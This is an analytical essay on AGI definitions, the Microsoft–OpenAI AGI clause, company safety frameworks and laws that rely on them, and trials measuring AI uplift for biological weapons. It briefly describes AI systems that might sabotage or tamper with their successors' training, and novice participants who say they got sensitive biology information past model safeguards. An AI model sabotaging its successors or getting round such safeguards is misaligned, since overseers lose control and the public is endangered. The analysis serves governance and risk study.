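Other researchers have kept a single number or added more levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, but warns that models can use their strengths to cover for profound weaknesses. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that DeepMind's 2023 scale allowed only narrow and general systems, and proposed five levels of generality. Five levels would describe breadth better, but two equally broad systems could have quite different dangerous abilities.

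### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

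Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the clause as ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* describes a narrower loss, of access to whatever OpenAI developed after AGI. According to the same source, the clause was meant to keep Microsoft from gaining too much power through unlimited access.

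OpenAI therefore had something to gain by declaring AGI. With a safety threshold, a company usually has an incentive not to declare that it has been reached. In both cases, someone with a stake in the answer makes the judgment, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves a lot open to interpretation.

The companies first tried to solve this problem with a profit threshold. Under their 2023 agreement, according to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft, one of those investors, had put in about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from planning documents disclosed in court.

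The ability to generate profits is a bad definition of intelligence. A narrow system could be very profitable, and a general one might earn little if rivals offered something similar. It makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI was able to pay its investors in full. But the test was whether the systems could generate those profits, so someone might still have had to make and defend a forecast.

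A second remedy followed in October 2025, when the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, which made a declaration harder to abuse. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), a verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But a declaration would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

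In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they signed another agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was dead. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). These appear to be the latest terms as of December 2026.

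OpenAI never put the clause into effect, but the companies still had to negotiate who would decide that AGI had arrived and what would follow. The label mattered because rights and payments depended on it, and its scientific merit had little to do with that. But this history also gives the skeptic some support, because the companies eventually tied those rights and payments to dates and sums of money, and could have done so from the start.

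Safeguards are harder to schedule by date than contractual obligations are. Two companies can agree on what each will owe the other in 2030 without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. But a developer that promised stronger safeguards by a certain date might find that its models had gained a dangerous ability a year earlier. The developer needs a trigger based on what the model can do, and a test for one dangerous ability is a better trigger than a judgment about general intelligence.

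### The case for a common scale

General scales of AGI levels are most useful in conversation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects widely differing definitions. One requires success at three of five set tasks, while another requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. On the DeepMind scale, the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's definition is closest to Virtuoso AGI. Two people who argue about whether AGI has arrived may find that they agree about what the models can do but have different levels in mind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the 2023 paper, at least at its start, as a modest attempt at a common language that researchers could later revise.

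Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped the Levels of AGI scale would settle how to define AGI. In *Import AI 348*, Clark (2023) suggested that the next time someone tried to define AGI in policy, people could point to the scale and move on to what to do about AGI. The scores, stages and profiles that followed suggest that the scale did not settle the definition. A scale can also replace an argument about whether a system is AGI with one about which level it has reached, and if no decision depends on the level, that is still an argument about words.

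A single level is also a poor way to tell the public about AI, because a rising level conveys only improvement. Toner observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep getting better but also keep failing, often in confusing ways.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. This would tie safeguards to a general scale of intelligence. The companies would have to decide what counts as a step, and any company close to the next one would have a reason to dispute the definition. They could define each step by particular dangerous abilities, which outsiders could test more easily, but the scale would then be a set of domain thresholds under a more general name.

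## What the thresholds in company frameworks say and trigger

Each threshold in a company safety framework concerns a particular danger and comes with a promised response. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and still listed version 3.4, from July, as the newest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI appears not to have published a successor yet.

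Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover overlapping dangers in different words.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Known weapons: AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. Novel weapons: AI can stand in for scarce world-class specialists. | High: AI gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: AI enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people. | AI gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
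| Cyber | No threshold | High: AI automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: AI does this with unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack. | AI helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
| AI research | AI could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. | High: AI is worth a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: AI fully automates research. | Acceleration: use of AI has made progress substantially faster. Automation: AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. |
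| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| What crossing triggers | Weapons: named safeguards. AI research: security and monitoring projects, and in some cases outside review. | High: security controls and, for biology and cyber, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too. | A safety case, internal approval and a recommended level of security |
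| Promise to stop | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High without adequate safeguards. Halt development at Critical until the company has specified safeguards. | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable. Further development needs adequate security. |
| Grounds for departing from it | Competitors' conduct, or too little evidence about it | Another developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | Similar models have weaker protection, or open release would do more good than harm |

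### Differences in the wording

The companies measure what a model adds against different baselines. OpenAI's biology threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google's uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model could add much more to the tools of 2021 than to the chatbots of 2023, so two companies might reach different verdicts on it even if they agreed about everything it can do.

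Google's misuse thresholds are also closer to risk thresholds. To judge whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale, an evaluator has to consider how many people would attempt an attack and how successful they would be, as well as what the model can do. This partly meets the skeptic's demand that companies look at harm. But Google gives no number for severe scale, so its verdict is hard to dispute. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes something a model does "without human intervention", which a test can show much more directly.

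Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The company can still restrict a model that is unusually good at hacking, but the policy doesn't require it to at any level of hacking ability.

Companies set their thresholds for AI research at very different levels. Anthropic gives the example of a company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. One of OpenAI's two indicators for Critical is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that pace lasted a year, it would fit five of Anthropic's example years into one, for a gain of about 59,000-fold. A company whose progress had exactly doubled, plausibly because of automation, would therefore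 be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's indicator. Google's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no figure, so the company could argue either way about whether it had crossed it.

OpenAI's other indicator is a superhuman research agent, which a company might have before its progress speeds up that much. Google also has a higher threshold for full automation. But an announcement that a company has "crossed its AI research threshold" means little unless the reader knows which company's threshold it refers to.

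### Safeguards or arguments

Some thresholds commit a company to protective measures, while others commit it only to study the model further and defend its decision. Anthropic has both kinds. OpenAI's High thresholds lead to safeguards, but the company chooses most of those safeguards case by case. Google's thresholds mainly lead the company to make an internal argument about risk.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are the most specific. At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing classifiers and other safeguards. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

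Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe later. The company expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they might tamper with the training of their successors. Its own plan for this threshold is to describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. The threshold does not require Anthropic to add any particular safeguard, though readers may learn a lot from the description.

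Its plan for automated AI research looks more demanding. Anthropic says it will:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats
- systematically assess how its models behave
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programs combined

Much of this work, however, began before the threshold was crossed. It overlaps with the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on jailbreaks on October 6, before the target date of January 1, 2027. That was five weeks before it declared that it had met the research threshold, so the declaration cannot have caused that work. The prospect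 of crossing the threshold may have prompted it, but the roadmap's deadline could have done so too.

Outside review depends more directly on the threshold. At least one outside reviewer must examine the full Risk Report and publish an assessment if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. But this rule applies to particular models, and Anthropic did not base its declaration on any current one. Zinner notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The declaration alone may therefore not have triggered the review requirement.

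Anthropic also says what it thinks every leading developer should do at each threshold. For automated research, these recommendations go far beyond its own plan. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use its models, or stolen copies of them, to do significantly more catastrophic harm. It should also be able to restrain malicious insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these standards on its own.

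OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework gives examples of suitable safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards chosen for a release are enough, and company leaders can accept or reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds no stated level of assurance in the sections on safeguards and objects that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two safeguards can both reduce a risk while one stops far more attacks than the other.

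The requirements also vary by danger. A model with High biological ability needs protections against misuse before release. A model with High cyber ability needs those too, and it needs protections against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use at OpenAI. High ability in AI research requires only security controls, because OpenAI treats that level mainly as a warning to prepare for Critical.

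In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI removed two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The argument that thresholds only rename decisions therefore holds for these two levels.

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must approve the argument before release, but Google does not promise to publish it. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. When a model reaches one, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which may simply raise the alert threshold if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. These require an assessment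 of residual risk but not a full safety case.

Google recommends a level of security for each critical level, using a five-step scale from the research institute RAND. Security level 2 should stop most individual professional hackers, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 routine operations by the most capable states. Google recommends a strengthened level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for accelerated AI research, and level 4 for automated AI research. But it may use weaker security than it recommends if it judges its existing security adequate.

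An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is positive about the new tracked levels and tighter security but describes the framework's governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited. The governance section is one paragraph long and does not name a person or committee.

A safety case, meaning an argument that a model is safe, can be better than a list of safeguards. A company could install every classifier on a list and still release a model whose safeguards attackers easily get around, whereas a good safety case would have to address those attacks. But outsiders can check whether a company has a classifier much more easily than they can judge a safety case they haven't seen. OpenAI may also be moving toward safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured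 safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That rule would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had reached a named capability level.

### Promises to stop

OpenAI's promise about Critical models has the strictest wording. The company says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard itself and had not yet written it when it published the framework. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

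On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The halt clause can give a company a strong reason to finish its safeguards, but the company decides when they are finished. The clause sets no minimum length for the halt, and no outside body has to agree that the new safeguards are good enough.

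Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause, but it promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

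Neither promise covers the situation a pessimist would expect, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. Its reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the earlier worked example on private costs gives it some support. The standard of proof is harder to defend. Both promises require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it is uncertain about its competitors, neither promise binds it.

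Some flexibility of this kind already existed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

All three companies can take competitors' behavior into account, but under different conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

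Google may count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk. It may also accept lower security than it recommends if others use the same level for similar models. It does not promise to announce either decision. OpenAI's condition at least stops two companies from each citing the other as they lower their safeguards, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. Google's security rule would allow both to settle at the lower level.

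### The changing meaning of "ASL"

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In its first policy, in September 2023, an ASL was both a class of models and a set of safeguards for that class. An ASL-3 model had certain dangerous abilities, and Anthropic needed the ASL-3 safeguards before it could train or deploy one. Anthropic's record of changes confirms that the term referred to models as well as safeguards, although Williams and Freund describe the original levels only as safeguards.

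A single number was easy to remember, but it worked well only if dangerous abilities developed at the same time. A model might be able to help with a biological weapon long before it could do much AI research. If one ability moved the whole model up a level, Anthropic would have to apply safeguards designed for abilities the model did not have.

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced capability thresholds for what models can do and kept "ASL" for groups of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to particular abilities. Describing a model's safeguards as ASL-3 no longer implied that the model had every ability once associated with that level.

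The same revision replaced one safeguard threshold with a "checkpoint" at which Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its preparations. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself, adapt and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped committing to particular tests in advance, because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

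In March 2025, Anthropic removed another link between the levels when it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic has a good reason to abandon a single scale, but not to abandon thresholds, since biology and AI research can each have one without sharing a number. The old promise was useful because it required Anthropic to describe the next danger before the current one had fully arrived. The new promise only requires Anthropic to reassess when new safeguards are ready.

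Since February 2026, "ASL" has referred only to safeguards that Anthropic already maintains for existing models. For future abilities, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. "ASL-3 protections" is still a useful name for a set of measures that people can examine today, but they can no longer use it to predict what Anthropic will do when a model reaches the next threshold.

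### Thresholds in law

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None of these laws specifies, for example, how much help with a weapon makes a model too dangerous to release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, follow their frameworks, and explain how they apply safeguards based on their assessments. The law defines such a risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers choose the thresholds themselves and may use several tiers. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the revised version with a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the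 RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

Companies can, however, keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The legal penalty may therefore not apply to a company's most ambitious promises.

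The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring capability thresholds. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories define measurable tiers based at least partly on what models can do, including one tier their model has not yet reached. Where tiers do not suit a risk, signatories can justify another way of deciding what is acceptable. They agree not to go ahead with a model unless they judge the risk acceptable.

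Lawmakers still rely mainly on computation and revenue to decide who is covered. SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the company's revenue.

These are crude measures of danger, but a company can work out in advance whether they apply to it, and a regulator can check them against records. If the law applied only to models with a dangerous ability, someone would have to test a model to find out whether its developer had a duty to test it. A company that tested carelessly might conclude that the law did not apply. The revenue limit spares small companies and universities the paperwork, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

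Anthropic's policy recommends relying more on judgment, with third parties deciding which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate, while trying to avoid burdening smaller companies. The EU already allows some judgment, since the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the limit.

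## Biological weapons: can anyone tell when a threshold is crossed?

Companies have tested their models for biological dangers more than for any others. If evaluators can tell anywhere that a model has crossed a threshold, they should be able to tell here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all responded to models that came close to a biological threshold, but mostly without deciding whether the models had crossed it.

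### Safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, a stronger tier of safeguards than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It applied them anyway because its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic later explained that, as test results improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, so the threshold did lead it to treat the two models differently.

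The new classifiers targeted extended help with making a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare these measures at the time of its previous model, which did not need them. It is hard to know whether it would have built them without a threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but has since kept and improved them.

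OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and added the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind issued early warnings instead. In August 2025, for example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction.

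Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its assessments, lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April, as having likely crossed the threshold for known weapons. In June, the system card in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* said the company treats Mythos 5 as having the ability this threshold describes, and by August Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold. By saying it "treats" the model this way, Anthropic commits to safeguards without making a claim about what a novice could do with the model.

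### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results are not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high.

Many of the tests are sets of questions that a computer grades. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such benchmarks made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They are useful because people can compare the scores across companies and over time, but models soon became too capable for them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own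 specialties.

Evaluators learn little when a model passes an easy test. In the earlier invented example, a new model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that 99 percent of dangerous models pass a quiz, but so do 90 percent of harmless ones. Failing the quiz would be reassuring, because it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 4 percent, but passing raises it only to 32 percent.

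The developer in that example still has reason to add safeguards, because the 32 percent chance of danger is well above the 12.5 percent at which they become worthwhile. It can add them without finding out whether the model is dangerous. This is the argument for a precautionary declaration, and it is a good one when safeguards are fairly inexpensive. Anthropic says it was able to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

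Expensive measures are harder to justify when a company has only failed to rule out a danger than when it has confirmed one. The company will find it hard to defend a long pause to its investors, and harder still to persuade a rival to pause too. Anthropic hoped to use thresholds to press others to act, but that depended on determining whether a model had crossed one.

Evaluators have more trouble telling when a model has crossed a threshold in biology than in cybersecurity, where they can give it a test network and see whether it breaks in. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that the relevant threshold for cyberattacks was better defined and that biological risk is harder to observe and measure.

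### Measuring uplift with people

A skeptic about thresholds would say companies should measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, instead of asking whether it has crossed a line. Uplift trials try to measure this.

Early trials found little evidence that AI models help people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 in planning a biological threat. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

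Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 found a larger effect. Participants, in groups of eight to ten people, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. The result contributed to Anthropic's doubts about the model. But the groups were small, and a grader's opinion of a written plan doesn't show that the plan would work.

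Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used eight sets of tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

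The people in these studies did not have to make anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes practical ability as the missing link in such studies, but it reports a pilot with only ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had a well-equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no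 instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the work, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

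This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they saw without models, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Even that was informative, because the experts and experienced forecasters the researchers surveyed had expected models to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

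How long that reassurance should last depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people learn at the bench and struggle to put into words. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better chatbots might change little. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 do better on the same questions. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which has long warned about these risks, but the first is based on records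 of the models' answers and gives good reason to expect a larger effect from today's models than from those of mid-2025.

### What a trial cannot settle

METR counted four frontier models released during the Active Site trial. Participants received new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared six months later. By then, a company deciding whether to release its newest model could learn from the trial only how helpful older models had been.

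METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quick tests mean. If a trial found that models with a certain benchmark score gave novices little help, evaluators could interpret the scores of the next few models more confidently. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of full attention, while its $1.9 million cost was less than METR's figure for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. The plan also assumes that a company can correct its mistakes. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

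Even an up-to-date trial might not show whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because readers could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is significant help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not so worried about an effect of that size, but would worry about one closer to tenfold, or about people gaining abilities they could not otherwise have had. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find.

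It would be easier to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold if the threshold included a number, such as Karnofsky's 10 percent chance that the novice succeeds. In the Active Site trial, 5.2 percent of people with models completed the core tasks. They had a stocked laboratory, worked with a harmless virus and did not have to release anything, so their task was easier than a real attack. The models of mid-2025 were therefore probably below Karnofsky's line, although with only 77 people the true completion rate could be a little over 10 percent. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from how companies have written their thresholds, and they could remove that part without any new biological evidence.

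A trial also measures only success at tasks, whereas an attack requires somebody to want to carry it out, get the materials, avoid being caught and release the weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future trial would imply if it found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, the risk from them rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same.

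Estimating the harm directly requires a number for each of these steps. Anthropic tried this for novel weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given group attempts to build such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that a successful group's weapon is used or escapes at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplied together, the low figures give 1 in 200,000 for each group and the high ones give 1 in 500, a range wide enough to support almost any decision. Thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low and points out that the chance of success must depend on how much the AI helps.

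The estimate still has an advantage over a bare declaration, because a critic can accept one figure and dispute another. But one of those figures is the model's contribution, so the estimate still requires an answer to the question the trials were trying to answer.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's other weapons threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past ones. It originally covered models that could significantly help groups such as teams with expert support. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that could substitute for the scarce human expertise needed to develop such weapons.

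There is a reasonable case for the change. If a shortage of world-class specialists stops most groups, a model that can replace those specialists removes the main obstacle, while "significant help" might describe any software that saves an expert a few weeks. Thezvi accepts replacing specialists as the primary scenario but worries about looking only at one path. A model could also find a method that needs less expertise, or speed up enough routine work that a team could make many more attempts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a model may now provide significant uplift without meeting the threshold.

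The timing makes the change look worse. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but *Five Things* (2026) quotes the company as calling that judgment "much less clear" than for any earlier model. The old wording would have made the same judgment harder to reach. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic still added safeguards for both novel and known weapons, even though it had concluded that the model met only the threshold for known ones. The narrower wording therefore mattered less for users than for what Anthropic could tell governments, because announcing that a model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons would have been a much stronger warning than adding another precaution.

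The judgment is still not easy under the new wording. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this later model is probably below the threshold, but finds that the conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, Anthropic compared the model with people who could spend two to three hours on the task. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They also object that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these dangers before release, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other risks.

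A trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit, and that success in original research is harder to define than success in following an established procedure. Yet *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that experts are the people to worry about, because AI will make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. If so, novice trials could keep producing reassuring results until well after the more serious risk had arrived.

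### A list of precursor abilities

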